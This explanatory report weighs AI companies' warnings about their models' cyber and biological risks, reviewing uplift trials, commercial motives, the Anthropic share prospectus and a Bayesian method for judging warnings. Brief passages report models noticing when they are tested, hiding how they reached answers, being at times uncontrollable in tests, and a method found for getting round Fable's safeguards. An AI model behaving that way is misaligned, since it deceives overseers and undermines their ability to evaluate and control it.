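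The specialists who tested the model on biology described it as a force-multiplier for the speed and breadth of expert research. Two rated it at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. They also found invented citations, needlessly complicated designs, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when pressed. Some of its mistakes would have ruined the work if uncaught. These reviewers were qualified to catch them, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a novice could do with the same advice.

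#### The companies' own uplift trials

In Anthropic's chemistry trial, seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better, but with only three in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

In the biological trial, five three-person teams, each with a PhD biologist, tried to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. Anthropic describes no comparison group, and all five plans had critical gaps.

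Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, and independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

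Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise cannot show that the specialists would have won without it. There were only six pairs, so skill or luck in one or two of them could explain the ranking. The time saved is also an estimate, since nobody did the work without AI. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it only weakly supports a conclusion about weapons.

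#### Why Anthropic decided that the model fell short

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its verdict on CB-2. The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out a flawed plan after noticing the flaw. Other weaknesses may be easier to fix. For example, Anthropic expects better prompting and software to reduce the invented citations.

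Anthropic also argued that AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Sceptics often make the same argument against the companies' warnings. If it is a good reason to doubt that Mythos 5 can replace leading experts, it is also a reason to doubt that exercises on paper show significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gives the argument much more weight in the first case than in the second.

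Outsiders helped with much of this testing by building tests, probing the model and grading plans. But Anthropic reports no outside check on its biological conclusion comparable to METR's testing, which supported the company's separate conclusion about automated AI research.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved either about ten people at most or only short tasks. This one recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

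The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus. The researchers chose 77 people at random to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference between their results would probably be due to the models.

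Participants worked alone and received safety training but no technical instruction. They knew the goal of each task, but had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models' safety classifiers were off, so filters on the public products can't explain the result.

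Hong and colleagues had said in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the core task at which most people succeeded | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people with good attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

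The main comparison is very uncertain because it rests on only nine successes. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models either cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, about 17 percent would succeed with it at the upper limit.

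The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer succeeded in both groups, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was roughly an 85 percent chance that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times. These figures deserve less weight than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, although several versions of it gave broadly similar answers.

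People with AI also tended to get further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of people succeeded with AI than without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as "a positive trend". That description is fair, but the study did not find that AI enabled novices to finish the work.

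So the trial neither shows uplift nor excludes it. It makes a very large average benefit to novices from those models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The interval is too wide to treat the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices, or the 1.4 as an established benefit.

#### What it says about the 2025 warning

The trial is unusually relevant to Anthropic's decision of May 2025 because people in the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 without the classifiers that Anthropic had just added. Many of them also had the kind of basic scientific education that Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help such people. Nine months later, the trial, a much better test, could not rule it out either, though it made dramatic help look less likely. The precaution was reasonable given what Anthropic knew, but it was not proof that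 Opus 4 could turn students into weapon-makers.

The result surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest but still expected AI to double the success rate.

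Forecasters had expected too little of models on tests. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey in which the median respondent thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but models had already done so. People in the field seem to have underestimated the models' knowledge and overestimated what novices could do with it. That is a reason for caution about company exercises in which experts judge on paper how much a model would help someone else.

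#### Why it doesn't settle the question for 2026

Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models, the newest of which became available only partway through the study. Later models are more capable on many tests, and people may have become better at using them. The participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might help a model identify what went wrong.

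But the 2025 models already outscored experts, and that did not produce a clear benefit in the laboratory, so higher scores in 2026 do not show that the benefit has appeared. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of a group using AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models. By October, nobody had published such a repeat.

A large part of the problem is that trials are slow compared with model releases. In METR's account of the trial, one of its co-authors reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and that setting it up took four people more than a year. He proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models, to check the quicker tests that companies run before every release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which the companies making the warnings could easily afford. One of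 its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, though the funders had no authority over the design.

### Hands-on skill

Sceptics of the biological-weapons warnings say the real obstacle is practical skill. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching, such as how to keep a sample clean or notice that an experiment is going wrong. A chatbot can describe these things, but its description may be no more useful than written instructions for riding a bicycle.

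Much of what participants reported fits this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the one task where the researchers could compare model use with performance, people who used the models more did no better than people who used them less.

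Other results fit less well with the idea that the novices failed only because they lacked practical skill. Most people succeeded at one core task, including more than half of the internet-only group, even though the researchers had expected it to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. A much harder task depended heavily on choosing the right materials, and there the models often gave wrong answers. The models' mistakes therefore also held the novices back, but a better model could correct them, so this part of the problem may already be shrinking.

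The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, while an attacker would have to obtain both without being noticed. But they worked alone for eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. A determined group could take longer and divide up the work.

#### People who already have the skill

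Another reply is that, although novices are unlikely to succeed, the people to worry about are trained biologists. They can already do the practical work but may lack knowledge of a neighbouring speciality, which is the kind of gap models seem best at filling.

How much danger a model adds depends heavily on how likely its user was to succeed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding and a model doubles it. The novice will still almost certainly fail. If the same model raises a skilled team's chance from 10 to 15 percent, the increase is smaller in proportion but adds far more danger per attempt. The total risk also depends on how many novices and skilled teams would try, which nobody knows.

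Anthropic's June claim was about such teams, so the trial of novices doesn't refute it. The company's own evidence for the claim is suggestive. Specialists valued the model's help, and the crop exercise gives some reason to think biologists could use the model to work outside their field.

OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. The model introduced a new idea, and several rounds of laboratory experiments tested its proposals. This is better evidence that a model can contribute to real laboratory research than any score on a list of questions. But the project studied what the model could do, and did not compare how skilled people performed with and without it.

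There are also reasons to doubt that skilled attackers would gain much. Someone with years of training already knows more, so the model can add less. Each of Anthropic's planning teams had a biologist with a PhD and someone skilled at using AI, but they still left critical gaps in their plans. A government able to steal Mythos 5 could also hire many of the specialists the model is supposed to replace, and Anthropic does not believe governments are prioritizing such a theft.

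The need for hands-on skill is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot can make a lone beginner dangerous, but a much weaker reason to doubt warnings about trained people, which need their own evidence. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but he expects these to be harder to run because teams of experts are more difficult to recruit than students, the work needs closer oversight, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task.

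## Whether commercial interest explains the warnings

An AI company that calls its model dangerous is also implying that the model is powerful, so its warning deserves less weight than one from someone with nothing to sell. This commercial interest doesn't make the warning false, and whether it is true has to be checked against independent evidence.

Motives therefore matter most for forecasts of harm and ratings of biological risk, which outsiders can't look up.

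### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants a stronger reaction than the facts justify.

Suppose a danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a company always wants the public to react as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. Exact figures are useless, because the company would add 10, the public would learn to subtract 10, and the company would add more. But a rough message can still be credible. In the standard model, the company can honestly tell the public whether the danger is above or below 30. The public reacts to "low" as if the danger were 15 and to "high" as if it were 65. At exactly 30, the company would like a reaction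 of 40, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public could learn nothing from its messages.

The theoretical model is simpler than real warnings, but it suggests that a biased speaker is more trustworthy on broad categories than on degree. For example, a company's claim that its AI model is unusually good at attacking software can be informative even when its claim that large-scale attacks are much more likely this year is not.

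A costly signal can convey more, provided it is costlier for people who are faking. In Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find a university degree harder to get, having one is evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. Suppose being believed is worth $1 billion to an AI company, and delaying a product would cost an insincere company $2 billion. A sincere company might lose only $500 million on balance, because it expects the delay to spare it a disaster. Only the sincere company would then delay. If being believed were worth $100 billion, both would, so a delay wouldn't show which company was sincere.

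*Decoding Intentions*, a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies these ideas to AI and includes a case study of how companies release language models. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down, and describes four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public promise, spend money at the outset that it can't recover, commit to paying in instalments later, or pay up front for something whose cost it may recover. Anthropic's free credits for partners in Project Glasswing are closest to the last kind, since some partners may become paying customers.

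Even a warning that badly hurts a company's own interests shows only that the company believes it. OpenAI may have been sincere when it warned about GPT-2 in 2019, but it misjudged how soon people would misuse such models.

The marketing and sincerity explanations predict different behaviour.

| | If the warnings are mainly marketing | If they are mainly sincere | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before there is a product | Little reason to warn | Warnings anyway | Sam Altman wrote about extinction in 2015 |
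| Evidence | Impressive but vague | Details that outsiders can check | Named flaws, but no comparison of attackers with and without the model |
| Less capable models | Also sound dangerous | Get milder ratings | Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 well below Mythos 5 |
| Restrictions | Short and cheap | Last until safeguards are ready | Two months, then a public release with filters |
| Promises | Dropped when they become expensive | Kept | Anthropic withdrew an important one in 2026 |
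| When a warning brings penalties | The company plays the danger down | Its assessment stays the same | Anthropic stressed how ordinary the disputed capability was |

The first row is some of the best evidence that the warnings are sincere. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But these statements are about AI in general, so they don't show that a company's description of a particular model at launch is accurate.

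Anthropic's record on its safety promises counts against it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company took back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would be a mistake if other developers carried on. That may be right, but the commitment was a weak constraint if the company could withdraw it when competition intensified. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing.

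The two explanations can also both be true. A company might sincerely believe in ten dangers and publicise only the three that make its product sound impressive. Each warning would then be honest, but together they would give a distorted picture.

### What the warnings may earn

Anthropic's revenue offers little support for the simplest version of the marketing explanation, that fear attracts customers. On 6 April, the day before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic said that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Mint. The announcement can't have caused that earlier growth, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributes mainly to the programming assistant Claude Code.

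Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, months after the most famous warning. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus, attributes the slowdown to models that people disliked, strong competition from Astra, and the customer data rules that came with Fable. Business customers apparently care a lot about quality and terms.

A more direct gain is the ability to charge higher prices. Mint reports that Anthropic would eventually charge Glasswing participants five times as much for Mythos as for Opus. The price may partly reflect what the model costs to run, but customers will pay it more readily if they believe the model can do work that otherwise requires the best human specialists.

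By far the largest possible gain was from the share sale. On 19 November Anthropic became the first of the leading AI companies to list on a stock exchange. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total sale at more than $107 billion, including planned private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. They hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the sale price. The founders, who have the most influence over what Anthropic publishes, therefore had an enormous financial interest in what investors thought of the company.

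Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value don't show whether its warnings raised that value. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Both cuts followed ordinary financial news. The warnings may have attracted some investors and put others off, but the estimates don't show how many there were of each.

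### The critics and the charge of regulatory capture

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made one of the bluntest accusations of commercial motive. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported in September that he thought AI fears were designed to generate cybersecurity business, and that any company would like customers to be "hysterical about their product". He had been milder in March, when Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him: "Warning is good, scaring is less good". In July he urged policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

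Huang's opinion is no more disinterested than Anthropic's, though that doesn't make him wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so rules that slowed the industry would reduce its sales. Nvidia was also an investor in Anthropic, which gave Huang a reason to want the company to do well. His disagreement with Amodei is older than Mythos. Fortune (2025) was already describing a "war of words" between them in the summer of 2025.

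David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. For example, a large company might welcome expensive safety tests because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. Sacks had political reasons to attack Anthropic, since he had served an administration in open conflict with the company and had called it "woke" and "leftist".

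The laws Anthropic asks for are the best test of his accusation. Its policy framework proposes licensed evaluators and tests for catastrophic risk, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. That fits the capture theory. But Anthropic also says that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. A company that mainly wanted convenient rules would more likely want one lenient federal law to replace fifty state ones.

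A subtler form of the accusation, which is harder to dismiss, is that rules about catastrophes may cost a company less than rules about the everyday failures of its products. Khlaaf says that Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to problems like ordinary chatbot errors. The safety bill Anthropic has proposed applies only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. That threshold would exclude most of the harm AI products currently do, but it would be sensible for a law about catastrophes, and Anthropic could support other laws as well.

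Regulation might still be a good idea even if the warnings are partly self-serving. In a letter quoted by City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones noted that views ranged from fear of the end of humanity to suspicions of "marketing hype" before share sales, and wrote that "either way, governments must now step in".

### What the warnings cost

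Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the general public for two months, though nobody outside the company can tell how much it lost. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because computing power was scarce and chips that weren't running Mythos could serve customers of other Claude models. Anthropic also knew it could sell a model of this class later.

The credits for Glasswing partners are worth up to $100 million, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Companies also commonly give free samples to win customers, so the credits provide very little evidence about whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere.

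Anthropic's rule about customer data is better evidence. The company keeps the data of Fable's users for 30 days so that it can detect and study attempts to get round the safeguards. It said in June that this had "real costs for us with customers". Businesses that handle confidential information often dislike such rules, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. Anthropic accepted a continuing disadvantage against its rivals to limit misuse, which would have been unnecessary if it only wanted headlines about how dangerous its models are.

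#### The June directive

Anthropic's most dramatic setback came on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using the two models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), so Anthropic is not the only source for its existence.

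The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for its share sale earlier that month. Investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off the company's best products again.

Some people thought Anthropic had brought this on itself with its warnings. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." But the warnings weren't the only possible cause. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for "any lawful purpose". The company had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The refusal cost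 Anthropic business, which suggests that it will give up revenue for a principle, though a different one from preventing misuse by criminals.

The immediate trigger was a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers discovered the method and that Amazon told the White House. Amazon's alarm is more believable because it risked hurting the company's own investment of about $8 billion in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells competing models, and some analysts suspected that it didn't mind seeing the leading company suffer a setback.

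The directive is weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere in April, because a penalty that a company neither chose nor expected reveals little about its sincerity. CSET's brief similarly notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly". After June, though, every leading AI company knew that a government might act on talk of danger. The US government had asked OpenAI itself to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it took a risk that Anthropic hadn't clearly faced in April. The later warnings are therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

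In April, Anthropic emphasised how far Mythos Preview exceeded earlier models. In its June reply to the order, it said that the capability in dispute was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5, and that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use. These positions are compatible, because the April claims were about unknown flaws and difficult exploits, while the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. But the emphasis changed when the company's interests did, so readers who discount Anthropic's warnings because of its motives have the same reason to discount its reassurances.

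The commercial explanation had some support in this case. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed capability normal for any model that helps people write secure code. Many of them work for companies that use such models, which gives them a stake in the dispute but also puts them in a good position to judge it.

#### OpenAI's delayed model

In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Giving up a planned release while competing for customers is expensive. But the concern was the model's own behaviour in tests, not what criminals might do with it, and a model that behaves badly is also a poor product. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a sale for safety, though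 it offers little evidence about the company's warnings of misuse.

### The share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first describe the risks of its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI argues that this changes how much weight Anthropic's warnings deserve. For years, talk of existential risk had almost no downside for the company and set it apart from competitors, but when it makes such statements in a prospectus, it is legally liable for them.

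The IPO filing that Anthropic made public in October has 335 pages, of which 93 describe risks. In the filing of SpaceX, which owns an AI developer and listed in June, about 38 of 277 pages describe risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's statement that people could misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons". Anthropic also admits that people may get around its safeguards, or that it may turn them off by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

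Legal liability adds less weight to the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing than it first seems to, because it mostly punishes omissions. Shareholders can sue if a company fails to mention a danger that materialises, but hardly anyone will complain if it lists one that never does. Lawyers therefore advise companies to mention everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in share sales at the University of Florida, says that long lists are common. A careful lawyer would write roughly the same warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

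Statements of fact are more useful, because a company can get into trouble for making them up. Outsiders had complained that they couldn't confirm Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and the prospectus repeats that account. Repeating it to investors doesn't prove it, but Anthropic would be in more trouble if it had invented it.

Anthropic has also made some admissions that a company would be unlikely to want to advertise. In a draft described by Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, it wrote that its models may notice when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also describes safety work as "resource-intensive" in the draft but gives no figure for spending on it. It had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety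 during a sample week in July.

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus and found it less alarming than the company's usual statements. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If the company thought fear was its best pitch to investors, it missed a good opportunity to use it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, instead describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company presents itself as the responsible choice. Both views can be right, since Anthropic would like investors to believe that AI is dangerous in general but safe when Anthropic builds it.

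The prospectus is also a useful check on what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making clear that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If investors or regulators have to choose between Amodei's promise and the prospectus, they should rely on the prospectus because it has legal consequences.

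An insurer's view would be more informative than any of this, because an insurer loses money by underestimating a risk and customers by overestimating it. Anthropic says that a catastrophic accident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. A public market in policies against AI catastrophes would give outsiders a price to compare with the companies' claims.

### Who else has given warnings

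The marketing explanation becomes less convincing if people without Anthropic's or OpenAI's commercial interests independently reach the same conclusion. Ten organisations repeating one company's briefing add little evidence beyond the briefing itself.

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). The agencies don't sell AI models, but a frightening threat helps to justify their budgets, and people will blame them if they stay silent before an attack. They also have a reason to keep quiet. Mint points out that the US government has long hoarded software flaws that others haven't discovered, for use against adversaries, and that a successful Glasswing would make many of them useless.

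The agencies can see secret intelligence about attackers that neither company can. But Anthropic had been briefing US officials about Mythos since at least March, so some of the officials' alarm may have come from the company. Britain can judge more independently because its AI Security Institute runs its own tests. But the institute depends on the companies for early access, and City AM cites a Financial Times report that the institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

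Mint considers the competitors who joined Glasswing a good reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously, especially Google, which sells rival models and wouldn't normally help to advertise a competitor. But Google is also one of Anthropic's investors and earns money by renting it computing power. Other partners, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, benefit when customers worry about attacks. Every partner also received free use of a tool that finds flaws in its software, which was a reason to join even for those that doubted the talk of catastrophe. Their participation is fair evidence that the model is useful, but weak evidence about how much damage attackers would do with it. The evidence of usefulness would be stronger if the partners kept using the model at five times the price of Opus.

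People can also mistake a company's decision for independent evidence when forecasters rely on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which some forecasters expected governments to restrict an AI release soon, and cited Anthropic's withholding of Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Citing both the withholding and those forecasts would count Anthropic's judgement twice.

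Employees know far more about their companies' models than most outsiders do. In late November, less than a week after the share sale, Axios published a story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers and had at times been impossible to control in tests. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

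Many people who work at these companies own shares or hope to, so a story like this could cost them money. Anthropic's shares fell below their sale price for the first time that same morning, although the fall may have had other causes. The sources also accused executives of greed, which makes it less likely that they were trying to advertise their employers. However, they were anonymous, which reduced their personal risk and prevents readers from checking what each of them had seen. Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning from Anthropic in September and giving his warning under his own name.

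The warnings from Coxon and the unnamed employees are good evidence that people inside these companies are really afraid, but not independent evidence that the fear is justified. Colleagues see the same tests and discuss them, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to work there. The warnings were also mainly about companies losing control of their models, so someone could accept them and still doubt that Claude would help a criminal bring down a power grid.

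## How to weigh a new warning

A reader can't judge how far to believe a company's next warning from the company's motives alone. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, makes that judgement more explicit. The reader first estimates how likely the claim was before the warning, then how often the company gives such a warning when the claim is true and how often when it is false. The first of these frequencies divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the warning gives no reason to change the original estimate.

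### A selective company and an alarmist one

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30 of every 100 new flagship models make a real jump in the ability to attack software, meaning they are, say, at least six months ahead of the earlier trend. A selective company warns about 80 percent of the models that make a real jump and 40 percent of those that don't. An alarmist company warns about 95 percent and 90 percent, respectively.

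| | Selective company | Alarmist company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 30 real jumps | 24 | 28.5 |
| Warnings about the other 70 models | 28 | 63 |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 2 | 1.06 |
| Chance of a real jump after a warning | 46% | 31% |
| Chance of a real jump after no warning | 13% | 18% |

A warning from the selective company should raise a reader's estimate from 30 to 46 percent, because 24 of its 52 warnings are correct. A warning from the alarmist company should raise it only to 31 percent, even though that company could truthfully say it had warned about nearly every dangerous model it built. Readers can learn little from a company's correct warnings unless they also know about its false ones.

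The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30 percent chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 6 to 7, which is 6 chances in 13, or about 46 percent.

How much a warning should raise the estimate depends heavily on the rate of false warnings, which nobody has measured for any AI company. If the selective company warned about only 20 percent of its ordinary models, its warning would raise the estimate to 63 percent. If it warned about 60 percent of them, the estimate would rise only to 36 percent. To measure the rate, researchers would have to count the models a company released without a warning as well as those it warned about. A warning that requires the company to give something up is more informative because the company will probably issue fewer false ones.

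### Adding other people's evidence

Now suppose a government institute tests the model on a new cyber range. A model that is a real jump would pass 80 percent of the time and an ordinary one 10 percent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8. A pass would raise the odds that the selective company's model is a real jump from 6:7 to 48:7, or 87 percent. The same result would bring the alarmist company's model to 78 percent, so which company gave the warning matters much less after the test than before it.

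The ratio of 8 applies only to the claim that the test measures. Success on a range with no defenders is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded bank, so the ratio for that claim would be lower. The ratio would be close to 1 for a saturated benchmark, which ordinary models also pass.

Reports from a company's partners are harder to combine. Suppose the estimate starts at 46 percent again, and three partners each report finding far more flaws than usual. Each would report this 90 percent of the time if the model were a real jump, and 30 percent of the time if it weren't, because the company gave them free usage and new tools that would turn up more flaws even with an ordinary model. One report has a ratio of 3 and raises the estimate to 72 percent. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27 and an estimate of 96 percent.

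That multiplication is wrong, because the partners share the same access and tools. If free usage explains the first partner's results, it probably explains the others' too, and their reports would have arrived whether or not the model was special. In the extreme case where the partners always agree, three reports provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 72 percent. The weight of the second report depends on how much more likely a real jump makes it *once the first report is known*. A partner that ran an older model on the same code with the same budget would add much more, because it would have removed the explanation the other two share.

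### From capability to harm

Even 87 percent is only confidence that the model can do something. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires three more numbers, which are also invented here. If a real jump has a 50 percent chance of giving attackers substantial uplift, they then have a 60 percent chance of using it in serious attacks, and those attacks have a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, multiplying all four probabilities gives about 0.5 percent, or one chance in 190.

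More capability testing could raise the 87 percent to 100 at most, which would make the answer 0.6 percent. But if the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent instead of 2, the answer would be 2.6 percent. That chance is the least certain of the numbers, the hardest to estimate, and the one that affects the answer most. A year without a catastrophe barely helps in estimating it, since good defences could prevent one even if the warning were true.

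Many people don't need this number to decide what to do. A hospital should spend $200,000 on faster patching if that cuts its yearly chance of a $10 million ransomware attack by more than two percentage points. But governments, insurers and the companies themselves need some estimate of the worst outcomes, and several groups have tried to produce one.

### The risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, with and without various assumptions about AI.

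| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

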